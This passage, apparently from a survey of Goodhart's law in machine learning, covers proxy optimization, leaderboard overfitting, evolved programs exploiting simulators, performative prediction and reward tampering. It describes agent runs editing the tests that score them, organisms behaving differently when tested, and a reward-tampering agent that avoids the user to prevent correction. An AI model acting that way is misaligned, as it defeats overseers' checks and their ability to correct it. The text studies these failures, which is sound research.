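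If the path starts inside the region and the proxy and goal directions are less than 90 degrees apart (here they are 53), the first stretch always raises the goal. After each turn, the path points further away from the proxy's direction, so the proxy gains less per unit of distance and later stretches are more likely to lower the goal. Every method that fully maximizes the courier's proxy ends at the same corner, so the route matters only if optimization stops before reaching it.

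Karwowski and colleagues generated 30,400 test cases from grid worlds, tree-shaped environments and random environments with up to 512 states. They built each series of proxies by blending the goal with an unrelated reward in different proportions. In 19.3 per cent of cases, performance on the goal rose and then fell as optimization pressure increased. That figure counts drops of any size and depends on the mix of environments and proxies, so it is not an estimate for real training runs, but it shows that optimizing an imperfect proxy often causes no decline.

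The remedy is to stop optimizing early. The designer supplies an angle θ at least as large as the angle between proxy and goal, and optimization stops when the proxy gained per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the maximum possible rate. For the courier robot, sin θ is 0.8. The proxy rises at the maximum rate before the turn and at 0.45 times that rate after it, so the robot stops at the turn.

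The rule prevented every drop in the experiments, but it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. It protects against the worst goal within the angle θ, and the true goal is usually more favourable. If the courier's goal were 2x + y/2, stopping at the turn would give 2.25, while continuing would give 3. The rule also requires a reliable value for θ and the frequencies of all the actions, which are hard to estimate in large environments.

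### Ranks versus sizes

Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores, while reinforcement learning also responds to their size. In one experiment, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* raises the absolute value of each proxy score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and keeps the score's sign. This leaves the ranking intact, so best-of-n would choose the same outputs as before. But the highest scores become enormous, and a learner that responds to size will strongly favor the outputs that receive them.

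Researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with a KL penalty, on reward scores they had altered to have a heavy tail. They used a stronger reward model to represent the goal. The goal score rose and then collapsed, while the proxy score generally kept climbing. The heavy tail was artificial, and the researchers do not claim that ordinary reward models have one.

Heavy-tailed rewards can defeat a KL penalty, as the earlier theorems show, but best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely as before. The paper turns this into a bound for scores whose tails fall off at least as fast as exp(−(x/s)^θ), where s sets the scale and θ now measures the tail. A value of 2 corresponds to normal-like tails, and anything below 1 allows heavy ones. The winner's average proxy score then grows no faster than

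(log n)^(1/θ).

With θ = 0.5, going from 1,000 samples to a million only quadruples the bound. The bound doesn't apply to power-law tails, which are too heavy. If scores exceed x with probability 1/x³, the highest score averages about 14 at 1,000 samples and 135 at a million. This average grows much faster, but it is still finite for any number of samples.

These limits rule out runaway proxy scores, but the highest-scoring outputs can still be bad. In the earlier example, the over-scored candidates all had a goal value of −3 and none scored above 7 on the proxy, yet best-of-3,000 nearly always chose one of them.

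For reinforcement learning, the paper recommends replacing KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in probability more heavily. Second-order Rényi divergence equals log(1 + χ²), so it is closely related to the penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues use. When Rényi divergence is kept below a fixed limit, the proxy gain stays bounded for the same class of tails. In the experiments, the goal's value typically rose and then levelled off instead of collapsing.

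A second test trained a model to find strings of tokens that a reward model would overrate, even if they were nonsense. Under the KL penalty, an independent reward model's scores rose and then fell. Under the Rényi penalties, they rose and approached a plateau. All the penalties had the same weight, but Rényi divergence of order 2 or more is never smaller than KL divergence, so some of the added stability may come from optimizing less.

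### Where the scoring error lies

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) argues against ranking search methods by risk, which should be possible if each method had a fixed effect. It is a single-author framework paper with no new experiments on language models. Its main illustration is an exact calculation for a system with five possible outputs and two alternative proxies.

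| Output | Starting probability | Goal | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates two rare outputs, d and e. Proxy B overrates a, the most common output and the worst.

Three procedures then optimize each proxy. The first stands in for changing a model's weights and can shift probability freely between outputs. It multiplies each probability by e^(λ × proxy), with λ up to 20. The second is best-of-n, with n up to 4,096. The third stands in for revising a prompt. It can move probability only a limited amount, along one fixed scale from a to e. Wahi does not claim that real training or real prompts follow these formulas.

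The system starts with an expected goal of 0.31. Wahi's numbers give the following results.

| Procedure | Highest goal, proxy A | Final goal, proxy A | Final goal, proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-like | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Best-of-n | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Prompt-like | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

With proxy A, the prompt-like procedure gives the best result because its limit keeps it from concentrating on e. With proxy B, the same limit doesn't help, because the overrated output is already common and a small shift is enough to exploit it. The weight-like procedure does slightly better than the others with proxy B, but all three end with much worse results than they started with.

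The final results also depend on where each procedure stops. Under proxy A, best-of-8 reaches a goal value of 0.68, the highest in the table, but best-of-100 falls to 0.29. Doubling the prompt-like procedure's limit would lower its final goal value from 0.60 to 0.40. If we stop all three procedures when the proxy score reaches about 0.79, the goal value is 0.68 for best-of-n, 0.67 for the weight-like procedure and 0.60 for the prompt-like one. The prompt-like procedure, which had looked safest, then does worst because its single scale raises d and e along with c.

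Checking each proxy's correlation with the goal before optimization would have separated the two. Across the starting system's outputs, the correlation is 0.93 for proxy A and −0.43 for proxy B. Proxy B therefore fails the condition Laidlaw and colleagues set, and the goal falls as soon as optimization begins. Proxy A meets the condition easily because its errors are large on only 4 per cent of outputs. For a proxy like this, the choice of method and stopping point matters most.

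Distance from the starting system doesn't determine the ranking either. In another of Wahi's examples, three outputs are equally likely at the start, and the proxy overrates only the second. A policy that moves towards the first output has a KL divergence of 0.28 nats from the starting system, and its proxy score overstates the goal by less than the starting system's does. Another policy moves slightly towards the second output, with a divergence of 0.013 nats, and its proxy score overstates the goal by more than the starting system's does.

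KL divergence can still limit the damage when errors are bounded. Wahi notes that if the error always lies within an interval of width w, its average cannot change by more than w·√(KL/2), whichever method produced the new policy. For w = 1 and best-of-2, the limit is 0.31. Above 2 nats, the limit is not useful because it exceeds w, and the average can never change by more than w anyway.

Restricting how much text a prompt revision may change does not limit how much the model's behaviour changes, since one new line can affect its response to every later input. Wahi cites a production system in which an automated prompt revision led a model to use vocabulary that made its evaluator, another language model, more likely to pass its explanations. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the system's precision at identifying defects stayed the same.

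## Do supervised learning and evolution show the same failures?

Supervised learning and evolution both show Goodhart failures, but the failures differ greatly in size. Reusing test sets thousands of times has typically lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point, whereas evolved programs have earned perfect scores for worthless behaviour. Neither a supervised learner nor an evolutionary search has a model of its evaluator, so these failures cannot depend on knowledge of the evaluator.

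### Training loss and test scores

Developers have two proxies for a model's accuracy on new data. Training loss measures the model's mistakes on the training examples, and the test score measures its accuracy on examples that developers keep out of training.

Training loss is the weaker proxy because a large enough model can lower it by memorizing the training examples. *Goodhart Taxonomy* classifies many cases of overfitting as extremal Goodhart. Early in training, changes that reduce mistakes on the training examples usually help on new data too. Further optimization can produce models that have memorized individual answers, and for those models a lower training loss no longer means better results on new data.

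*CoEval* (2026) gives a small example. Researchers trained a model with half a billion parameters to memorize 200 public science questions. It then answered all 200 correctly, but only 74 per cent of 100 new questions that tested the same ability. Before this training, the figures were 62.5 and 53 per cent, so the training also helped with new questions, but the gap grew from about 10 points to 26. The trained model outranked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on the public questions but not on the new ones.

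If a model never trains on the test examples, and they come from the same source as the new data, its test score differs from its expected score on new data only by chance. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recommends keeping the test set in a "vault" until the end, because choosing the model with the fewest test mistakes partly selects for good luck on those examples.

Suppose 1,000 models all have a true accuracy of 90 per cent, and a developer scores each on the same 10,000 test items. The standard deviation of a score is

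√(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000) = 0.003,

or 0.3 percentage points. If the models' errors are independent, the best of 1,000 scores lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The winner therefore appears to be about 91 per cent accurate, one point better than it is. As in Smith and Winkler's example of equally good options, this regressional error costs the developer nothing but a false impression. With only 100 test items, the winner would appear to be about 98 per cent accurate.

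Real models tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the effect. If the errors in any two scores have a correlation of 0.75, the winner's excess falls by half, to about 0.5 points. Real models also differ in quality. Suppose their true accuracies average 80 per cent, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of 1,000 then scores almost 10 points above average, and by the regression formula luck accounts for less than 0.2 points of that lead.

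*Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) separates this situation, where someone designs all the models before scoring any, from adaptive reuse, where each new model can draw on earlier scores. Adaptive reuse can inflate test scores far more. On a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions, the best of 1,000 sets of random guesses scores about 51.6 per cent. If someone then reverses the answers in every set that scored below half, and answers each question by majority vote across all 1,000 sets, the vote scores about 60 per cent on the test but still only 50 per cent on new questions.

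### New test sets for old benchmarks

Researchers had compared image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs, for almost a decade. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the original procedures to build new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model's drop in top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if it is among the model's five best guesses, was equivalent to about five years of progress.

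The ranking of the models hardly changed between the old ImageNet test and the new one. The best model on the old test came third on the new one, and the fourth-best model came first. AlexNet, an early neural network, ranked 64th on both.

Recht and colleagues consider three possible causes of the fall in accuracy: random variation in the new images, researchers adapting their models to the old test, and the new images being harder. Random variation would usually account for about one point at most. Later models lost less than earlier ones, even though their designers had more old scores to work from, which suggests that adaptation was not the main cause. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test corresponded to 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test.

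Harder images can produce this pattern without any adaptation. In a simple model that Recht and colleagues offer as an illustration, every classifier has a skill, every image has a difficulty, and difficulties follow a normal distribution. To apply it, convert each accuracy into the point on a standard normal curve below which that share lies. If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, every classifier drops by the same distance along the curve. A drop of 0.45 comes close to the actual CIFAR-10 results:

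| Classifier | Old test (%) | New test (%) | Old test, shifted by 0.45 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment PyramidNet | 98.4 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9 | 89.7 | 90.1 |
| ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 85.6 |
| cuda-convnet | 88.5 | 77.5 | 77.3 |
| Random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 73.0 |

The shift preserves the ranking of the classifiers and lowers the scores of the best ones by fewer points, because they are already far out on the flat part of the curve.

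Direct evidence also shows that the choice of images matters. For ImageNet, online workers had marked which candidate photographs showed a given object. When Recht and colleagues built a new test from only the photographs that most workers had marked, average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the old test. When they instead matched the workers' level of agreement on the old images, accuracy was 12 points lower. As few as ten workers judged a photograph, so some photographs would have reached the required level by luck. The new set may therefore have been harder than the level of agreement suggested, which would be a regressional error in building the test.

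Most of the fall is therefore probably not a Goodhart effect. Selection on the old test did not cause it, and it affected old classifiers as well as new ones. However, Recht and colleagues could not rule out that adaptation caused roughly the same fall for every model.

### What happened on Kaggle

Kaggle, which hosts machine learning competitions, provides a cleaner comparison because it usually splits each test set at random into a public and a private part, so neither should be harder than the other. Entrants see their score on the public part throughout the competition, and their score on the private part decides the final ranking.

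*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) examined 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In most of them, private scores rose in step with public ones. The largest competition scored by accuracy had 35,247 submissions and about 249,000 public test items. Even if all the submissions had been equally good and independent, luck would have added at most about 0.4 percentage points to the winner's score.

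A speech recognition competition had 24,263 submissions and only 3,171 public test items, so luck could have raised a public score by as much as 3.6 points. Yet its top submissions scored slightly better on the private test data than on the public data. In a competition to predict insurance purchases, the top tenth of submissions scored about one point worse on the private data.

Five of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy showed larger gaps. One did not have a properly random split. Three had a public or private part with 90 to 209 items, and the last had about 4,000 items that came from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest a minimum of 10,000 test items. They don't rule out mild overfitting, because small gaps were still more common than expected by chance in the largest competitions, especially among the top submissions.

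These results fit a weak regressional effect and give little sign of an extremal one. The majority vote over random guesses shows that reuse could have done much more harm, and Recht and colleagues suggest two possible reasons it didn't. Researchers may build on a new model only when it clearly beats the previous best, which limits what they learn from the test. Or ordinary training may produce only a narrow range of models, none of them much like a vote over random guesses. Photographs also stay the same no matter how often models are tested on them, unlike people who adapt to a classifier or events that a prediction influences.

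Overfitting to held-out data may be a bigger problem with smaller datasets. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examines automated searches for the best training settings, which compare settings by their scores on held-out data. About 40 per cent of runs overfitted to those scores to some degree. The elastic net, a simple linear method, was the least susceptible, which fits the explanation that a narrow range of models protects against overfitting.

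### Selective submission to language-model leaderboards

The companies that build language models know which leaderboards their customers read, even if the models themselves do not. Chatbot Arena, one of the best-known, shows visitors two anonymous answers to their question and asks which is better. It converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which each language model i has a strength πᵢ and beats model j with probability

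πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Arena let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. It found that Meta tested 27 private versions in the period leading up to the release of Llama 4. The paper acknowledges that many of its researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

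To measure how much luck could contribute, the same model was submitted twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point difference is unremarkable. If those margins are 95 per cent intervals, the highest score among 27 identical versions would be about 20 points too high on average.

Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. When a company picks the higher-scoring version, the gain is partly luck and probably partly real improvement. Singh and colleagues also simulated the practice, but they report a benefit of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another, so the simulation doesn't give a reliable estimate of the benefit.

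The statistical error here is regressional, as with the 1,000 classifiers, and collecting new votes after the choice would remove it. If a company deliberately submits many versions to get a flattering score, the failure is also adversarial, because the company wants a high rank and the leaderboard's users want an accurate one. Both failures can occur even if the language model has no information about the leaderboard.

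Access to the Arena's questions gives companies another advantage. About 7 per cent of the questions from December 2024 reappeared word for word the following month. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on different mixtures of data, then had GPT-4o judge their answers to a set of difficult Arena questions against those of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena questions (%) | Score on MMLU (%) |
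|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30% | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70% | 49.9 | 65.9 |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are specific to the Arena and may reflect overfitting. That is likely if the goal is general ability. But for someone who wants a model that answers questions like those on the Arena, the improvement may be real, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, wouldn't detect it.

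In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, the Arena's operator, thanked the researchers and promised improvements. A policy it updated in September 2025 limits the leaderboard to generally available models and commits LMArena to keeping a public log of changes in method.

### Leaked test questions

Many other leaderboards use fixed questions, which can end up in a model's training data. Researchers call this contamination. It raises the score without a matching gain in ability, so it is a causal failure if it is accidental. It is adversarial if the developer trains on the questions to mislead users.

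Two recent analyses disagree about how much contamination affects rankings. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compares 47 public models on 3,691 questions, in both original and reworded form. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved by more than three places. The method can detect contamination, since a model that the researchers deliberately trained on leaked questions fell 17 places on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. However, a model trained on the reworded questions rose three places, so the method does not catch developers who train on reworded questions.

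*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants, can reproduce whole test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. Across 20 benchmarks, giving these models no credit for leaked questions lowered some scores substantially and changed the ranking.

Rewording a question can miss some contamination, because it lowers the score only if the model relied on the exact wording. Withdrawing all credit for a leaked question penalizes a model even if it could have solved the question without the leak. The true effect on rankings could lie between the two estimates, though the analyses also cover different models and tests.

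### When evolution exploits a simulator

A test score averages many separate items, and a classifier can affect it only through its answers. In digital evolution, a candidate's behaviour often feeds into a simulator, whose output determines the score. A flaw in the simulator can cause an enormous error, and running it again gives the same wrong result. Evolution may therefore show more spectacular failures mainly because of the kind of proxy that researchers give it.

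Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected first-hand accounts of such failures in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. They chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions, so the collection shows what can happen but not how often. They say that a gap between the intended goal and the scoring rule is probably the most common way evolution surprises researchers.

In 1994, Karl Sims tried to evolve virtual creatures that could walk. Each creature was made of connected blocks, and its score was its average speed over ten simulated seconds. Some early creatures happened to be taller than others and fell over. A rigid tower that topples moves its centre sideways by about half its height, so a taller tower covers more ground in the same time. The search copied the tall creatures, random changes made some of the copies taller still, and those scored even higher. Eventually the population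 consisted of tall, rigid creatures that fell over or somersaulted.

Selection for speed in Sims's simulated creatures favored height, although nothing in the process represented the scoring rule. Height only had to vary, affect the score and pass to the copies. This is an extremal Goodhart failure, because speed came mostly from moving well among short creatures but from falling among very tall ones. Sims fixed it by letting each creature settle before its ten-second test began.

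In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to stop aircraft as they landed on a carrier. The simulator gave better scores for lower stress on the aircraft and pilot. It could only store forces up to a maximum size, and larger ones rolled over to zero, as a five-digit odometer does after 99999. Some of the evolved programs applied so much force that the simulator recorded none, and they received perfect scores. This is another extremal failure, because the score tracked safety for every force the simulator could store but not for larger ones. Nobody knew about the flaw, but exploiting it took only a random change that produced a large enough force.

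Lehman and colleagues describe a causal failure in GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolving changes to its code. In one experiment, a program's score depended on how closely its output matched correct answers stored in files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, although they were still broken. One of them had deleted the answer files, and the scoring code treated a missing file as a perfect match. The deletion was an intervention that raised the score without improving the output. A single random edit was enough to cause this failure, and selection did not need to favour it, since the deletion raised the other programs' scores too and gave the program responsible no advantage.

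Charles Ofria's experiment comes closest to an adversarial failure. He wanted to study how digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, coped with harmful mutations while their replication speed stayed constant. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system measured the mutant's speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Speeds stayed constant at first but then began to rise.

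The test environment always supplied the same inputs. A mutation made one organism stop copying itself when it received those inputs, so its measured speed was zero and the system kept it. Outside the test, it received other inputs and copied itself normally. Its descendants could then acquire mutations that made them faster without the test detecting the change. These faster lineages outgrew organisms that lacked this response, because the test still removed every such mutation from them. Lehman and colleagues compare the result to an animal playing dead in front of a predator.

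Ofria then randomized the test inputs, which helped but did not solve the problem. Organisms could replicate faster by performing certain tasks, and some now performed a task only part of the time. One that performed it half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test. Each mutation was tested only once, but its benefit lasted for generations, so a moderate chance of passing was enough. Finally, Ofria compared each organism's actual replication rate with that of its ancestors and removed any that replicated faster.

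Whether this case is adversarial depends on what counts as a goal. The organisms' replication worked directly against Ofria's aim, and the surviving ones behaved differently under test, as a deceptive agent would. They were adversaries if a goal can be whatever selection favours, but not if an agent has to represent its goal. Under the stricter definition, the failure was extremal, because the test inputs triggered behaviour that the organisms showed nowhere else.

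## When does acting on a proxy break its link to the goal?

The program's deletion of the answer files in the GenProg experiment is an example of causal Goodhart. Whether such a failure is possible depends on what the learning system, or the person using it, can change.

### Three places to intervene

Statisticians write selection and intervention differently. E[G | M = m] is the average goal value of cases whose proxy value happens to be m, while E[G | do(M = m)] is the average after someone sets the proxy to m. Suppose the goal is students' understanding and the proxy is their grade, both measured from the class average. Understanding has variance 1, and the grade adds an independent normal error with variance 0.25. Students with a grade of 2 then have an average understanding of 1.6. If a teacher changes every grade to 2, average understanding stays at 0:

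E[G | M = 2] = 1.6, but E[G | do(M = 2)] = 0.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three places where someone can intervene. In the diagrams below, arrows run from cause to effect and X is a third variable. The variances are chosen so that selecting cases with a proxy value of 2 gives an average goal value of 1.6 in every row.

| Intervention | Diagram | Average proxy | Average goal | Correlation afterwards |
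|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set a shared cause to 2 | goal ← X → proxy | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Set an intermediary to 2 | goal → X → proxy | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Set the proxy to 2 | goal → proxy | 2 | 0 | undefined, as the proxy no longer varies |

Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate the shared-cause case with two tests whose scores are correlated and a teacher who trains general test-taking skills. Scores on both tests go up. But if every student ends up with the same skill, a high score on one test no longer predicts a high score on the other. In the table, this intervention improves the goal more than selection would. However, the proxy no longer helps in choosing between students, so further selection on it achieves nothing.

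Acting on an intermediary between the goal and the proxy can break their link. For example, a student's understanding affects their answers, which determine their grade. If a teacher dictates the answers, the grade rises but understanding doesn't change. If the teacher explains the subject better instead, the grade rises because understanding does, so the link holds.

Manheim and Garrabrant call the third case metric manipulation. They note that if a teacher changes only some of the grades, they become less useful but not useless. For example, adding 2 to the grades of a random half of the class lowers the correlation with understanding from 0.89 to 0.67. Adding 2 to everyone's grade leaves the correlation at 0.89, even though nobody has learned anything. A proxy can therefore pass a correlation check after an intervention that did not advance the goal.

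### Selecting among candidates that act

*Goodhart Taxonomy* claims that pure sampling avoids causal Goodhart, which is right as long as nothing has interfered with the cases being sampled. Suppose a university admits students from the class in which the teacher raised half the grades. Students with a grade of 3 would normally average 2.4 in understanding, but here they average 0.86 because nearly all of them had their grades raised. The university only selected students, and from its side the extra points are just a large error. Its loss therefore looks regressional, although the teacher's intervention was causal.

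The same thing can happen with best-of-n when the candidates are runs of an agent that can edit files, rather than finished texts. Suppose one run in 1,000 changes the tests that score it. With 3,000 runs, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one does so, and a user who keeps the highest-scoring run will probably keep one that changed its tests, even though selection did not cause the tampering. As Wahi notes, this can happen without any representation of the evaluator's weakness.

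Garrabrant's claim therefore holds for options that do nothing before someone scores them. The table applies this to the main kinds of learner.

| Learner | What it can change before or after scoring | Can a causal failure occur? |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier chosen by its test score | Nothing | No |
| Best-of-n over texts | Nothing, if nobody acts on the rejected texts | No |
| Best-of-n over agent runs | Whatever each run can reach | Yes, inside a run |
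| Deployed predictor | The events it predicts, through people's decisions | Yes |
| Reinforcement learner | Its own outputs and whatever its actions can reach | Yes |

Garrabrant also wrote in 2017 that he could not "think of a good AI example" of causal Goodhart. He argued that most AI systems did not act in environments where it would be a problem, and that those that did could easily avoid it. The first claim was reasonable when the typical system was a classifier, but it is much weaker for systems that write and run code. For instance, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes coding models trained by reinforcement learning with a flawed test program, whose weak points include a configuration file that can alter how the tests run.

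Krakovna and Kumar (2019), in *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart’s Law*, had already classed reward tampering as an example of causal Goodhart, with the diagram goal → proxy ← W. The agent changes the proxy without affecting the goal by changing W, which might be the settings of the reward function or the human feedback that trains it.

### Predictions that change what they predict

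A predictor can change the world without acting itself, because people act on its predictions. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes a bank that estimates a high risk of default and therefore charges the applicant a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper calls such predictions performative. Accuracy on past loans is then a proxy for accuracy on the loans the bank will make using the model, and deploying the model can make the first a poor guide to the second.

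Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. Readers who know causal inference, they suggest, can think of deployment as a do-intervention that sets θ. A model θ* is performatively stable if it has the lowest average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

θ* = argmin over θ of E[loss(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ*).

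A model is stable if retraining it on the data that its deployment produces gives the same model back. Another model might still have a lower loss on the data that its own deployment would produce, so a stable model is not necessarily the best one to deploy. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) compares stable models to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

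Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. A loan example with invented numbers works the same way. Half the applicants are risky and half are safe. The model predicts a default rate of 0.5 + θ for the risky group and 0.5 − θ for the safe group. The actual rates are 0.7 + 0.2θ and 0.3 − 0.2θ, so the predictions are partly self-fulfilling.

| Model | Predicted defaults, risky group | Actual defaults after deployment | Average squared error |
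|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on loans made without a model | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Performatively stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Lowest error after deployment | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

If the bank keeps retraining, its prediction for the risky group rises from 70 to 74 to 74.8 per cent and settles at 75. The model with the lowest error, however, overstates the risk. This pushes the risky group's default rate further above 50 per cent and the safe group's further below it. Outcomes are easier to predict when their rates are far from 50 per cent, which reduces the error by more than the bias adds.

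Whether a model fails here depends on the bank's goal. If the bank wants forecasts that match what happens, the stable model succeeds. If it wants fewer defaults, none of the three models helps, because the two groups' changes cancel out and half of all applicants still default. Lowering the error by changing borrowers' outcomes without reducing total defaults would then be causal Goodhart.

Retraining doesn't always settle down. Perdomo and colleagues call D ε-sensitive if changing the parameters by some distance shifts the data by at most ε times that distance. Let β limit how quickly the slope of the loss can change, and let γ be the loss's minimum curvature. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most

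εβ/γ.

If this factor is below one, retraining converges to a single stable model. In the loan example, each round cuts the distance to that model by four fifths. Perdomo and colleagues also prove that the stable model is close to the best one to deploy when changing the model changes the data only slightly.

Sometimes no stable model exists. Suppose drivers avoid a road and prevent a jam when the forecast chance of one is 0.5 or more, but crowd onto the road and cause a jam when the forecast is lower. Retraining then alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1, both wrong. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) restores stability by letting the forecaster choose between models at random. Here, the forecaster could choose either 0.5 or a number just below it, with equal probability. Jams would then occur half the time, and no fixed forecast would have done noticeably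 better on the resulting data.

Even where a stable model exists, it may be impractical to compute. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that finding one is PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, even when the data are only slightly more sensitive to the model than the convergence theorem allows.

These results mostly show what could happen. In their experiment, Perdomo and colleagues used real credit records but simulated how borrowers would change their features in response to the model, a special case known as strategic classification. They tested whether retraining converges when borrowers react with an assumed strength, but did not measure how strongly real borrowers react.

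### An agent that can reach its own reward

A bank's model affects its data through other people, but a reinforcement learner may be able to directly change the process that rewards it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) examines when it has an incentive to do so. The paper uses causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show how the agent's decisions, its rewards and other variables affect one another. The agent can have an incentive to influence a variable as a means to reward only if a path of arrows runs from a decision, through that variable, to a reward. Even if such a path exists, the incentive may still be absent, because the diagram doesn't specify how strong each effect is.

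The running example is an agent that pushes diamonds and rocks around a grid. The designers intend its reward to be the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. The actual reward depends on two settings, one for diamonds and one for rocks, each either +1 or −1. The rock setting starts at +1, so the agent is wrongly rewarded for rocks. The agent can flip a setting by stepping on its tile, and visiting the user corrects both.

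In the diagram, an action can affect reward through the objects or through the settings. A standard agent that maximizes its observed reward uses both paths. It changes the settings so that diamonds and rocks each earn +1, then collects everything. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, it receives a reward of 3, while the intended reward is −1.

One remedy is for the agent to judge future states by its current reward function instead of the one it will have by then, so that changing the settings no longer raises the total it maximizes. The agent's behavior then depends on how it predicts its own later actions. If it takes into account that a corrected reward function would make it act differently, it has a reason to prevent the correction, so in the grid it avoids the user and gathers rocks. If it instead plans as though its current function would guide all its later actions, it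 has no reason to avoid the user or touch the settings, so the user corrects the reward function and the agent gathers diamonds. However, this second agent also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidental changes.

Another remedy treats the intended reward function as an unknown fact that the agent can't alter, and the user's corrections as evidence about it. This agent goes to the user as soon as possible. The designer must specify how corrections, including those the agent has distorted, relate to what the user wants. A variant avoids this requirement by using the reward function that the user would have chosen if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. Both versions still give the agent an incentive to gather information, which could lead to harmful behavior. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates the user.

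An agent can also leave the reward function alone and falsify its input. In a second grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens, and the reward function counts them as diamonds. Everitt and colleagues suggest computing the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from the camera image. An agent that needs accurate predictions has a reason to track where the real diamonds are, whatever the camera shows. This works only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly.

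These designs show that changing the agent can remove an incentive to tamper, but they don't support Garrabrant's view that causal errors are easy to avoid. They depend on assumptions that may not hold, such as that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. That assumption fails if people can inspect the reward function, because the agent might then change it to look more cooperative. The designs also don't fix a badly chosen reward function, and Everitt and colleagues leave turning them into practical algorithms to later work. A learner that works by trial and error might also tamper by chance, and if the training process records the inflated reward, training will reinforce the tampering.

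The label for this sort of tampering is also disputed. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* tentatively classifies it as adversarial, because deceiving the person the agent works for is easier than achieving the goal. Both labels can apply, since the adversarial variant can overlap with the others.

### One behaviour, several labels

Reward models often give longer answers higher scores, and Gao and colleagues use this to illustrate two variants of Goodhart's law. In their extremal example, longer answers are better within the usual range of lengths, but the reward model keeps rewarding length beyond that range. In their causal example, informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so the reward model learns to reward length even though length itself has no effect on quality.

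They call causal Goodhart "a generalization of regressional Goodhart". Their definition covers any feature that raises the score without improving the answer. Regressional Goodhart is the special case where that feature is random noise, which correlates with the score but doesn't cause better answers. Unlike Garrabrant's definition, theirs doesn't require anyone to intervene.

That requirement matters for the length example. Suppose informativeness has variance 1, and length and quality each equal informativeness plus an independent error with variance 0.25. Answers that happen to be 2 units longer than average are then 1.6 units better on average, so best-of-n would benefit from choosing them. A model that learns to pad its answers by 2 units does not improve them. If the reward model already measures informativeness and also rewards length, the random part of length acts as noise in best-of-n,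 and the loss is regressional. Gao and colleagues' broader definition fits this case best, which explains why they expected causal failures to look like regressional ones in their data.

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) takes the causal view of padding. In its diagram, the model's response affects surface features such as length, bullet points and a confident tone, and these affect the predicted preference but not the true one. The diagram therefore assumes that extra length never improves a response, which is disputed.

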